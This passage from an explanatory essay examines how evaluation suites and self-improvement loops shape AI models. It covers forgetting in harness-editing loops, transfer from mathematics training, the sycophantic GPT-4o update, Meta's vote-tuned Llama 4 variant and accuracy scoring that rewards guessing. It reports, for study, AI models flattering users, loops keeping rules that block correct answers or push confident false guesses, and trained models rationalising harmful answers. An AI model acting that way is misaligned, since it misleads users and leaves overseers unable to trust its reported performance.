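The procedure for new features made the agent explore more than necessary and blocked commands that need internet access, such as software installs. The time-management rules did not lower the score but made the agent 79% slower.

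A harness can avoid this kind of forgetting by containing different rules for different tasks. In an early version of the experiment, all the test-writing requests had the same wording, and Meta-Harness wrote rules that demanded test files when those phrases appeared and source code otherwise. It stopped writing such rules once the researchers varied the wording. A loop that no longer includes bug-fixing tasks gets no reward for preserving the ability to fix bugs, so it probably preserves that ability only when the two kinds of task are very easy to tell apart.

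Losses on earlier tasks can also come from ordinary software faults rather than a clash between task types. When *SEAGym* (2026) replayed earlier tasks on successive versions of an AHE harness, one version failed because an edit had broken the code that builds messages to the model. This fault would do harm under any mix of tasks.

### Similar requests, opposite instructions

Zhao and colleagues suggest that related tasks cause less forgetting. Bug fixing and adding features both require changes to a program's source code, while test writing does not, and the worst losses came from switching between bug fixing and test writing. But some of their results don't fit this pattern. After working on new features, Meta-Harness lost 66% of its score on bug fixing, the more closely related task, and only 38% of its score on test writing.

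Whether two tasks need contradictory behaviour may be a better guide. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Gemini 3.6 Flash and three methods, Meta-Harness, GEPA and ReasoningBank. GEPA rewrites a section of the agent's prompt. ReasoningBank stores a lesson from each task and retrieves the one whose original request looks most similar to the current one. The agent worked through 50 tasks of one type, then 50 of the next, and the researchers tested it on held-out tasks of every type.

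In one sequence, both types were requests to operate software tools, worded almost identically. The first type left out necessary information, so the agent had to ask for it. The second type was complete, and needless questions counted against the agent. GEPA gained 15.5 points on the first type, then lost 13.0 of them while learning the second. When information was missing, the agent asked for it 29.8% of the time after the first block and 11.2% after the second. ReasoningBank also had trouble, because it could not distinguish the two types by similarity. By the end, it retrieved a lesson from the other type for 52% of the requests with missing information.

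When the sequence moved between very different fields (science experiments in a text game, software tools and database queries), GEPA showed no forgetting, the reverse of what task similarity would predict. It added new sections to its prompt and left the old ones unchanged. In another sequence, however, it condensed seven sections about databases into one when it moved on to software tools, and a four-point gain on one of the databases disappeared.

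Instructions written for earlier tasks can also hurt performance on tasks that the loop has not reached yet. After the science experiments, GEPA's agent scored 5.5 points lower than the original agent on using software tools. After two blocks of database work, it scored 6.8 points lower on requests with missing information, probably because its prompt now included an instruction to explore first, when it should have asked a question.

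These losses are much milder than the collapse from 96% to zero. Averaged over four sequences, all three methods still ended above the original agent, by 3.7 points for GEPA, 2.5 for ReasoningBank and 1.4 for Meta-Harness. One likely reason is that the worst edit Zhao and colleagues found is code that blocks the right answer, whereas a model can sometimes ignore bad advice in its prompt. Chen and colleagues used held-out tasks throughout, so their losses can't come from losing a fit to particular items and are good evidence that task type has an effect.

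### Losses that an average hides

In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) followed agents through short sequences of simulated trading tasks and evaluated them after every update. They compared ten configurations, including a baseline agent that stores nothing between tasks. The tasks come in six families, such as markets with a steady trend and markets with sudden jumps.

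Several methods improved on new tasks under familiar conditions but not when the researchers changed how the market information appeared or which opponents the agent faced. SkillOpt, which edits a written set of skills, scored 0.76 above the baseline under familiar conditions and 0.27 below it under changed ones, on the benchmark's own scale. Both sets of tasks were held out, so the drop again reflects more than overfitting to particular items. SkillBoost, a method by the same researchers, did best on both sets, but its gain also shrank, from 1.60 to 0.54.

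To measure forgetting, Lin and colleagues tested the agents on one family after two updates on it, and again after three updates on other families. SkillOpt's score fell in 20.8% of cases, slightly less often than the baseline's 23.6%. The baseline had nothing to forget, so its falls must be chance, and the frequency alone says little. But when SkillOpt's score did fall, it fell by 5.6 on average, compared with 3.1 for the baseline. In the worst tenth of cases, the average loss was 12.7, compared with 7.5. (The figures don't quite fit together: 20.8% of 5.6 is about 1.2, but the study gives SkillOpt's average loss over all cases as 1.45.)

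Most of the other methods lost less than the baseline, so large losses are a risk of some methods, not all. However, they are easy to miss in an average. SkillBoost's score on the earlier family rose by 0.86 on average but fell in 21.3% of cases.

Giving a simple skill-editing method four candidate edits to choose from, instead of just one, also did not help under changed conditions. Its advantage there shrank by 1.46, while its advantage under familiar conditions grew by 0.19.

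### Does mixing the tasks prevent forgetting?

If the suite had contained both bug-fixing and test-writing tasks, the rule that only test files may change would have made every bug-fixing task fail, and the loop would probably have rejected it. A suite with several kinds of task should therefore prevent the crudest conflicts between them, but the evidence that it does more than that is mixed.

Chen and colleagues presented the four task types from their longest sequence in random order instead of in blocks. Meta-Harness's final gain rose from 0.8 to 1.9 points, but ReasoningBank's fell from 2.8 to 2.3 and GEPA's from 5.8 to 0.9. GEPA still had to fit rules for all four types into one prompt. The share of the prompt devoted to one database shrank from 37.0% to 5.8% over the run, and the agent performed worse on both databases at the end than at the start.

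Xu's results are more encouraging. In each of five rounds, the agent attempted 12 new tasks from each of five benchmarks and then edited its own harness. The benchmarks covered command-line work, bug fixing, office documents, banking and everyday apps. On held-out tasks from the same benchmarks, GLM-5.3 gained 5.3 points on average and GPT-5.6 Sol gained 5.0. Of the weaker models, GLM-5.3-Flash gained 1.9 points, which could be chance, and GPT-5.6 Luna ended below its starting point.

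Scores improved unevenly even though the suite had the same number of tasks of each kind. In three separate runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, the command-line and bug-fixing scores rose every time, while the other three scores each rose in some runs and fell in others. On five other benchmarks not used in development, the first run's harness gained about 12.5 points on average, but most of that gain came from one document-search benchmark, and the other four scores changed little.

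## Training models on mathematics and code: what carries over and what is lost

A harness can hold separate rules for separate jobs, but a model uses the same weights for all of them. Training on mathematics could therefore improve a model's legal drafting, or damage it. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem several times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A single run can need more than a million scored answers, so the method is best suited to mathematics and code, where a program can score them. The training problems then serve as an evaluation suite, because the scores on them determine which changes to the weights are kept.

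### Mathematics training and other tasks

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open-weight models that developers had tuned for reasoning. They used four benchmarks of mathematics, four of other reasoning (such as programming, science and planning) and four of tasks that need little reasoning, such as answering questions in a conversation or following instructions. Most of the models that did well in mathematics had failed to improve elsewhere. To measure this, the researchers defined a Transferability Index. Suppose a group $g$ has $n_g$ benchmarks, and the model scores $x_j$ on benchmark $j$ before training and $y_j$ after it. The average relative gain for the group is

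$$G_g=\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{j=1}^{n_g}\left(\frac{y_j}{x_j}-1\right),$$

and the index compares it with the gain in mathematics:

$$\mathrm{TI}_g=100\times\frac{G_g}{G_{\text{math}}}.$$

An index of 50 means the relative gain was half as large as in mathematics, and a negative index means the model got worse.

Models trained by reinforcement learning had higher indices than models trained by supervised fine-tuning, which means imitating worked solutions. But the models also differed in size, data and design, so Huan and colleagues trained two versions of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same set of about 47,000 mathematics problems. The supervised version imitated a larger model's solutions, while the reinforcement learning version got a reward for each correct final answer.

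| Average score | Original model | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks needing little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The paper gives the reinforcement learning model 60.0 on other reasoning tasks, but the four scores behind that figure average 51.0. On the last group, the index was −41.2 for the supervised model and +29.3 for the reinforcement learning model.

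Supervised training changed the model's word choices much more than reinforcement learning did. When the researchers asked for a resignation email, 158 word fragments in the supervised model's reply ranked differently in the original model's predictions, compared with 14 for the model trained by reinforcement learning. Many of the 158 were words like "Wait" and "Hmm", which help with a hard equation but not with an email.

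The index also depends on which tests are included, because relative gains give the most weight to tests on which the original model did badly. The planning test ACPBench, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4, accounts for 87% of the reinforcement-trained model's gain in other reasoning. A second supervised model has an index of +741.5 for other reasoning, mainly because the index divides by the gain in mathematics, which was tiny for this model.

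Some of the low starting scores probably reflect answers in the wrong format. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the same original model on ACPBench in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, and it scored 54.3. In another experiment, a smaller model scored 9.2 on MMLU-Pro, an exam with up to ten options per question, and 45.7 after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The smaller model probably already knew much of the material and learned to present its answers in a format the grader accepts, since mathematics problems could hardly have taught it the contents of the exam. This is an improvement for users, but training on any task with a strict answer format might have produced it.

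### What the 2026 experiments revised

Supervised training did poorly partly because it was stopped too soon. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics solutions. After one pass through the data, they saw much the same pattern as Huan and colleagues, with large gains in mathematics and small gains or losses elsewhere. After eight passes, programming had risen from 37.5% to 55.1%, graduate-level science from 44.1% to 63.3% and instruction following from 64.2% to 68.9%. InternLM2.5-20B recovered less fully, ending with an instruction-following score of 46.9%, down from 51.1% at the start.

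Training on mathematics seems to carry over more than mathematical content. Training on solutions to a toy arithmetic game raised the same Qwen model's science score to 53.0% and its programming score to 43.8%. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model learns general procedures from long solutions, such as checking a result or going back after a mistake. Those procedures also have a drawback, as the trained models became easier to misuse and sometimes reasoned their way into a harmful answer on the grounds that it was "for educational purposes". A suite of reasoning tests would show the improvement but not the increased risk of misuse.

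The mix of training data still made a difference. The model scored 66.9% in programming when trained on coding solutions and 55.1% when trained on mathematics solutions. On the AIME, it scored 60.3% after code training and 66.0% after mathematics training. Relative to the original model, mathematics training produced about 60% of the programming gain from code training, and code training produced about 89% of the mathematics gain from mathematics training. The two solution sets came from different sources, so their quality may also have differed, but transfer this strong would remove much of the harm from a lopsided suite.

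Transfer can be much weaker between other skills. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), reinforcement learning on any one of four domains raised a small model's score on a mathematics test by about 20 points. Its logic and puzzle scores improved mainly when it trained on logic or puzzles. A rising mathematics score is therefore weak evidence that the model is also getting better at logic.

The advantage of reinforcement learning over supervised training may come largely from the amount of data. In the usual comparison, reinforcement learning uses several attempts at each problem, while supervised training uses one correct solution. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave supervised training as many attempts as reinforcement learning had used, about 138,000, of which about 98,000 had wrong final answers. The supervised model then did about as well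 on general reasoning as the reinforcement-trained model. It did better still when 90% of the attempts came from the reinforcement-trained model and 10% from a larger one, but this method still depends on a finished reinforcement run for most of its data.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always preserve other skills either. Cheng and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, on mathematics problems from the earlier study by Huan and colleagues.

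| Test | Qwen, before → after | Gemma, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Tool use | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| Questions in conversation (CoQA) | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
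| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |

Training on the same problems moved the two models' planning and tool-use scores in opposite directions. Of the 14 tests outside mathematics, Qwen improved on eight and got worse on six, while Gemma improved on four and got worse on ten. Qwen gained an average of 3.4 points on these tests, but only 0.5 if CoQA is excluded. Qwen also got worse at following instructions, whereas the earlier study found a slight improvement.

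Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results by the strategies that a model uses. After training, Qwen used an average of 2.66 different strategies per question, down from 3.24. In their simplified mathematical model, reinforcement learning leaves only the strategies that worked most widely on similar training problems, in their original proportions. The chance of choosing a strategy that works on a new task is then

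$$P_{\text{after}}(\text{works})=\frac{P_{\text{before}}(\text{favoured by training and works})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{favoured by training})}.$$

Suppose a model uses strategy A on 50% of attempts, B on 30% and C on 20%, and mathematics training eliminates C without changing the ratio of A to B. If only A works on a new task, the model's chance of choosing it rises from 50% to 62.5%. If only C works, the chance falls from 20% to zero. The effect on another skill therefore depends on how often the model used each strategy before training and on which strategy the new task requires, and the mathematics score doesn't measure either.

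### How an average hides a collapse

Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CFA*, looked for such losses in models that handle both images and text. They trained three sizes of Qwen3-VL on one kind of task at a time: finding a path through a grid, answering questions about medical images, or solving visual puzzles. Then they tested each model on ten other benchmarks. In 20 of the 68 runs that had learned their task well enough to compare, the model lost more than 20% of its score on its worst benchmark, even though the average change was better than −5%.

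The most striking of these runs used CPO, a method designed to limit forgetting. The average change was +2.0%, while one benchmark fell by 44.6%. For that to happen, the other nine need to have gained only about 7.2% each:

$$\frac{9\times 7.2\%-44.6\%}{10}\approx +2.0\%.$$

In another run, the smallest model trained on path-finding, and its average change on the ten benchmarks was +0.4%:

| Benchmark | Before | After | Relative change |
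|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar (general images) | 46.7 | 59.0 | +26.3% |
| MathVision | 21.1 | 24.3 | +15.2% |
| MathVista | 56.0 | 64.2 | +14.6% |
| MathVerse | 37.4 | 42.7 | +14.2% |
| CharXiv, reasoning about charts | 28.0 | 28.8 | +2.9% |
| MMMU-Pro (university subjects) | 48.4 | 48.7 | +0.6% |
| CharXiv, describing charts | 60.8 | 57.4 | −5.6% |
| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | 58.4 | 52.5 | −10.1% |
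| DocVQA (documents) | 68.6 | 59.4 | −13.4% |
| CountBenchQA (counting objects) | 82.5 | 49.1 | −40.5% |

The model had become much worse at counting, but gains on three mathematics benchmarks offset most of that loss in the average. The plain average of the ten scores fell from 50.8 to 48.6, while the average relative change was positive because it gives more weight to benchmarks with low starting scores. Whether a self-improvement loop kept or rejected this model would therefore have depended on whether it used relative changes or plain scores.

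Picking the worst of ten results exaggerates losses a little, since some will be bad luck, but that can't explain a 33-point drop in counting, where the standard errors of the two scores are about 3 and 4 points. The middle-sized model, however, learned path-finding with almost no forgetting under the same method. Kumar and colleagues also found far less forgetting in four text-only models, so their figures are not estimates of what mathematics or code training does to a chat model.

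Their remedy, content-free anchoring (CFA), records the model's predictions on 1,280 sequences of random word fragments before training, then penalises the model for drifting away from those predictions during training. In each of the nine combinations of model size and task, the largest loss on any benchmark was between 0.1% and 9.1%. In the path-finding example, the model trained with CFA scored 79.6 on counting, compared with 49.1 without it, and was also better at path-finding. Because CFA does not require developers to guess which skills are at risk, it may help them protect skills that their suite omits. According to the researchers' analysis, random anchors can prevent accidental damage, but not losses in skills that conflict directly with the new task.

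### One factor behind most scores

The best argument that a narrow suite does little harm is that models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI, a research organisation, ranked models on 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings, and 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied factor analysis, a method for explaining many scores by a few hidden quantities, to 156 models and ten benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), the figure was almost 70%.

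These results are hard to explain if developers have merely trained their models to pass particular tests. They also suggest that a small suite can often distinguish a strong model from a weak one.

However, the number of factors depends on which tests are analyzed. *BenchMIRT*, from the non-profit research institute Ai2, combined six reasoning benchmarks with ten safety benchmarks and recovered two main dimensions, one for reasoning and one for safety. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyzed eight safety benchmarks alone and found that one factor explained only 47% of the variance and that three were needed for a good fit. None of these analyses can detect an ability that no benchmark measures.

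Even a very strong common factor would not show that a particular change helps every skill. The score of model $i$ on test $j$ can be written as

$$s_{ij}=\lambda_j g_i+u_{ij},$$

where $g_i$ is the model's general level, $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the test depends on it, and $u_{ij}$ is the rest. Models differ greatly in $g$ because newer ones usually have more computing, more data and better methods behind them. A single training run starts from one model, and it can raise one $u$ and lower another.

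For example, suppose five successive models score 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 on both mathematics and writing. Extra training then raises the last model's mathematics score to 65 and lowers its writing score to 55. The correlation between the two scores across the five models is still high, at 0.98, even though the extra training harmed writing. Epoch AI warns that comparing models released years apart raises correlations, because such models differ on almost any task.

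Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives two possible explanations for the common factor. In a "deep" world, a single ability underlies all the tasks, and raising it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. A narrow suite would be fairly harmless in the deep world, but in the contingent world any skill that developers stopped measuring could fall behind.

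In Epoch AI's data, the main component explained about half the variance. A second component, which was barely significant, separated models that were good at agent tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on it, hence the name "Claudiness". Epoch AI treats this as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents. The training experiments are better evidence because they change one model at a time. They suggest a mixture of the two worlds, with strong transfer between mathematics and programming and unreliable transfer to other skills.

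### Writing quality

A program can't check the quality of prose against a reference answer, and readers disagree about it. As a rough substitute, Ren and colleagues had another model rate replies to open-ended requests. The original Qwen model scored 14.7% on the AIME and 0.53 for reply quality. After training on full solutions, including the long reasoning, it scored 66.0% and 1.42. After training on only the short explanations at the end of the same solutions, it scored 17.0% and 2.11. Developers who judged the two trained versions by mathematics alone would keep the first, even though the grader rated the second's replies higher. Both versions scored higher than the original on both measures, so these developers would lose only the additional improvement in reply quality.

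OpenAI seems to have faced a similar choice with GPT-5.2, launched in December 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company's published results were particularly strong in professional tasks, coding and mathematical reasoning. Users soon complained that the model's prose was clumsy and hard to read. At a town hall for developers on 26 January 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed, saying, "I think we just screwed that up." Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2's writing quality was "screwed up" by OpenAI* (2026) reports that the writing was worse than that of earlier models, particularly GPT-4.5. According to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI "Screwed Up" GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*, Altman said that the company had put coding and reasoning first, and described the decline as a trade-off in the use of resources.

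Altman's account documents a choice of priorities, but it does not prove that benchmarks caused the decline, because OpenAI did not publish a comparison with a version of GPT-5.2 trained under different priorities. The coding and reasoning work may have harmed the writing directly, as in the runs where counting collapsed, or the company may have spent too little time on writing. In either case, better tests of prose might have exposed the problem before release, but OpenAI could also have seen it and launched the model anyway.

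Altman hoped that later versions of GPT-5 would write much better than GPT-4.5. It is hard to tell how far OpenAI has succeeded. Its announcement of a later model, *GPT-6 Astra*, leads with results in computer use, software, science and professional work. It also includes a customer's praise for the model's writing, but in the context of software testing. In August 2026, *The Best AI for Writing in 2026* (Chen, 2026) still found progress in writing much less steady than in coding and mathematics, though this was a journalist's impression rather than a measurement.

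## Chat models tuned to users' approval

A program can't measure whether a chat model's reply is tactful or helpful, but its reader can say whether they liked it. Developers can collect these reactions cheaply, on every subject people ask about. But people also tend to like flattery, confident answers and attractive formatting. Such approval helped shape an OpenAI model and a Meta model in April 2025, and in both cases people chose which version to release.

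### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, with several reward signals that score each reply for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT, along with fresher data and changes to how the model uses memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

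An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.7, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.6 and 0.8. If the thumbs signal makes up a share $v$ of the total reward, the honest reply scores higher only when

$$0.8(1-v)+0.6v>0.7(1-v)+0.8v,$$

which means when $v$ is below one third. Two changes that each raise $v$ by 20 percentage points would pass separate tests, but together they would make training favour flattery.

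Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before launch said its behaviour felt slightly off. Nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

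OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that research was not yet part of the release process. The tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, and none tested specifically for sycophancy. Sycophancy may even have counted in the update's favour, if flattery improved the A/B test results.

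OpenAI put the users' reactions ahead of the testers' doubts and launched the update. By Sunday 27 April it could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first report on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the second, it promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B tests look good.

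The reports are good evidence about the release decision, since OpenAI made it and knows what information it had. They are weaker evidence that the thumbs signal caused the flattery. OpenAI says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift, and neither report compares versions trained with and without it. The lack of a sycophancy test doesn't fully explain the release either, because OpenAI overruled a warning from its testers. A poor test score would have been harder to dismiss than the testers' feeling, but OpenAI might still have released the model.

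Users may not reward extra flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) ran an experiment in which 1,500 people made choices, such as about investments and charitable giving, often after talking to GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. When the researchers instructed the models to be more sycophantic, participants found them slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again. These differences are small, the ordinary versions were already sycophantic, and people may want more comfort when they talk about their own lives. Still, the users in OpenAI's A/B test may have liked something about the update other than the added flattery.

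### Has sycophancy fallen?

Sycophancy has fallen a lot by the developers' own measures. On OpenAI's offline test, where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 14.5 and two versions of GPT-5 scored 5.2 and 4, according to *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page on the benchmark-results site Wizwand. In early trials with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones, according to Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*. Anthropic reported that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower than Claude Opus 4.1, according to an online fact-check, *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026).

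Independent tests are less encouraging. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 102 other models from 17 companies 60 opening messages, two for each of 30 decisions, with the user leaning opposite ways in the two messages. Another model then counted the arguments for and against the user's leaning. On average, every model gave more arguments for it than against, and this imbalance has shown no significant trend since 2024.

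Both findings could be right. Developers may have reduced the kinds of sycophancy they test for, while models still choose arguments that suit the user. That habit may also do less harm than it seems. In the experiment, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after talking to an ordinary model than did people who decided alone. With the more sycophantic version, the effect almost disappeared.

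A sycophancy test that scores only single replies can miss most failures. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight current models in conversations where a simulated user sends five messages and keeps pressing for the answer they want. A judge model scores sycophancy in 390 scenarios and, in another 110, whether the tested model responds properly to the user's feelings and circumstances. Sycophancy failure rates ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 94% of the failures came after the model's first reply.

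These rates don't measure how often the models are sycophantic in ordinary use. Pulipaka and colleagues built two versions of each scenario and preferred one that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed. This makes the test harder, especially for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which is one of the eight models tested. They also tested no models from 2025, so their results can't show a trend.

When they instructed the models to put accuracy first, sycophancy fell in all eight, but the models became colder. Another prompt asked for both accuracy and warmth. The results for Gemini 3.8 Flash show how much the choice of score matters:

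| Prompt | Sycophancy failures (390 scenarios) | Failures to respond to feelings (110 scenarios) | Failures in all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 51.4% |
| Accuracy | 7.4% | 41.8% | 15.0% |
| Accuracy and warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% | 19.6% |

A developer who tested only for sycophancy would choose the accuracy prompt, and so would one who combined all 500 scenarios into one score, because only 22% of them test for warmth. The third prompt scores highest only if warmth makes up more than about 30% of the score. Pulipaka and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting the two scores separately. But they tuned the third prompt to their own scoring rules, so it might do worse on another test.

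### The Llama 4 that voters liked

Chatbot Arena ranks models by its users' votes between pairs of anonymous replies. The leaderboard gives each model a strength $\pi$, chosen to fit the votes, so that the chance of model $i$ beating model $j$ is

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j}.$$

The published scores put these strengths on a scale where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

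Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), which announced the company's new models on 5 April, advertised a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick, enough for second place. The public couldn't download this version, which Meta had "optimized for conversationality", as The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reported. A week later, the downloadable version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

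Meta had not explicitly broken the Arena's rules. The Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Meta's head of generative AI denied that the company had trained on test questions. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said the results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (The Decoder, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*).

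The operators also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted replies with many emoticons. It fell from second place to fifth when the Arena adjusted the scores for features such as length and formatting. Those features therefore explain part of its success, and the rest could come from its tone or from better answers.

The two versions of Maverick presumably had much of their training in common, so the gap between them is fairly good evidence that tuning for approval can win votes. The size of the effect is hard to judge, because models many places apart on the leaderboard often have similar scores. Meta's announcement gave no results for the experimental version on other tests, so it is unclear whether the tuning made it worse at them. The public version did reasonably well on standard tests, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on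 one combined index, despite its low rank with voters.

### Picking the best of many variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 variants on the Arena in the month before it released Llama 4. The researchers found these by collecting records of the site's comparisons, and they also counted ten private Google models between January and March. A company could test many variants and make public only the one it preferred. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, so they have an interest in the matter, as do the Arena's operators.

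Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model to find out how much luck matters. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. Arena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary statistical noise. But a company that publishes the higher score still gains 17 points by luck.

The main disagreement is over how large this selection noise usually is. Singh and colleagues' simulations don't settle it, because they give a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. The operators also object that the researchers chose the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. They estimate a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would raise a model's chance of beating an equal opponent from 50% to less than 52%. They add that the advantage disappears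 as new votes come in.

New votes remove the luck from a model's score, but not the effect of choosing the model to please Arena voters. Arena argues that any substantial gain must come from a better model, and that it is good to help companies find their best one. But "best" here means the model that these voters prefer on the questions they ask. If they like long replies with emoticons, models that write that way will keep winning as more votes come in, much as an agent that is good at refunds would keep scoring well on more tickets from the same support queue.

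Arena's operators first defended their policy by saying they publish a score only for the model a company releases. Simon Willison replied that this doesn't address the main problem, because a company can still submit dozens of models, release the top scorer and keep the other scores hidden. In its longer reply, Arena said private testing was open to every developer and its policy had been public since March 2024. It promised that if a company had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until that model had received 2,000 new votes.

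### The questions that Arena users ask

GPT-4o's flattery and the experimental Maverick's style concern what earns approval in a reply, which is a separate problem from the mix of subjects people ask about. A model could flatter users on any subject, so a better balance of subjects would not have exposed GPT-4o's flattery. Similarly, a sycophancy test would not reveal that a model had improved at programming puzzles but not at literature.

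The Arena's users are disproportionately software developers. In one published set of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mention *Star Trek* and none mention Chaucer. The site also excludes prompts longer than 12,000 characters, which rules out much work with long documents. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025, so a company with records of past questions can prepare for future ones.

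To measure how much such data might help, they trained three copies of a small Cohere model for the same number of steps, varying only the share of training examples that came from the Arena. The other examples came from a collection covering instruction following, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. They tested the models on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult Arena questions, with GPT-4o choosing between each model's answers and those of Llama 3.1 8B. They tested general knowledge with the MMLU exam.

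| Arena share of training data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the exam score fell slightly. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses a language model as its judge instead of human votes, so the result doesn't show that the same training would double a model's win rate on the Arena itself. ArenaHard's rankings agree very closely with the Arena's, but a correlation across models can't show whether this training would raise both win rates equally.

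This is still the more direct causal evidence of the two 2025 cases, because the researchers changed only the training data. It shows that Arena data produces a large gain on Arena-like questions without improving general knowledge. It is weak evidence of harm, because the model with the most Arena data lost only 0.6 points on MMLU, less than the model with 30% Arena data, and each model was trained only once. Training of this sort adds little factual knowledge, so tests of mathematics, coding and multilingual ability would have been more informative, especially since the Arena examples replaced training data on those subjects.

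The experiment also can't separate the subjects of the Arena questions from the style of the answers. The Arena examples may have taught the model to write in a way that GPT-4o prefers. To isolate the effect of the question mix, researchers would need to train on answers from a single source and change only the subjects.

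## Accuracy tests that reward guessing

A grader that compares answers with a reference isn't affected by flattery, but it usually gives zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this scoring is one reason language models still hallucinate, or confidently state plausible falsehoods. The researchers, three of whom work at OpenAI, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

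### Why guessing pays

Suppose a right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. A model with probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ points on average by answering and 0 by abstaining, so answering is better whenever there is any chance of being right. Even a blind guess at someone's birthday, which is right about once in 365 times, scores higher on average than "I don't know."

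A self-improvement loop scored on accuracy would quickly select for guessing. Suppose an agent gets 60 of 100 factual questions right and 10 wrong, and says "I don't know" to the other 30. The improver adds a line to the prompt telling the agent always to give its best guess, and the agent gets 6 of those 30 right. The development score rises from 60 to 66, so the loop keeps the line, even though false answers rise from 10 to 34.

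Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold $t$ and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The expected score from answering is then

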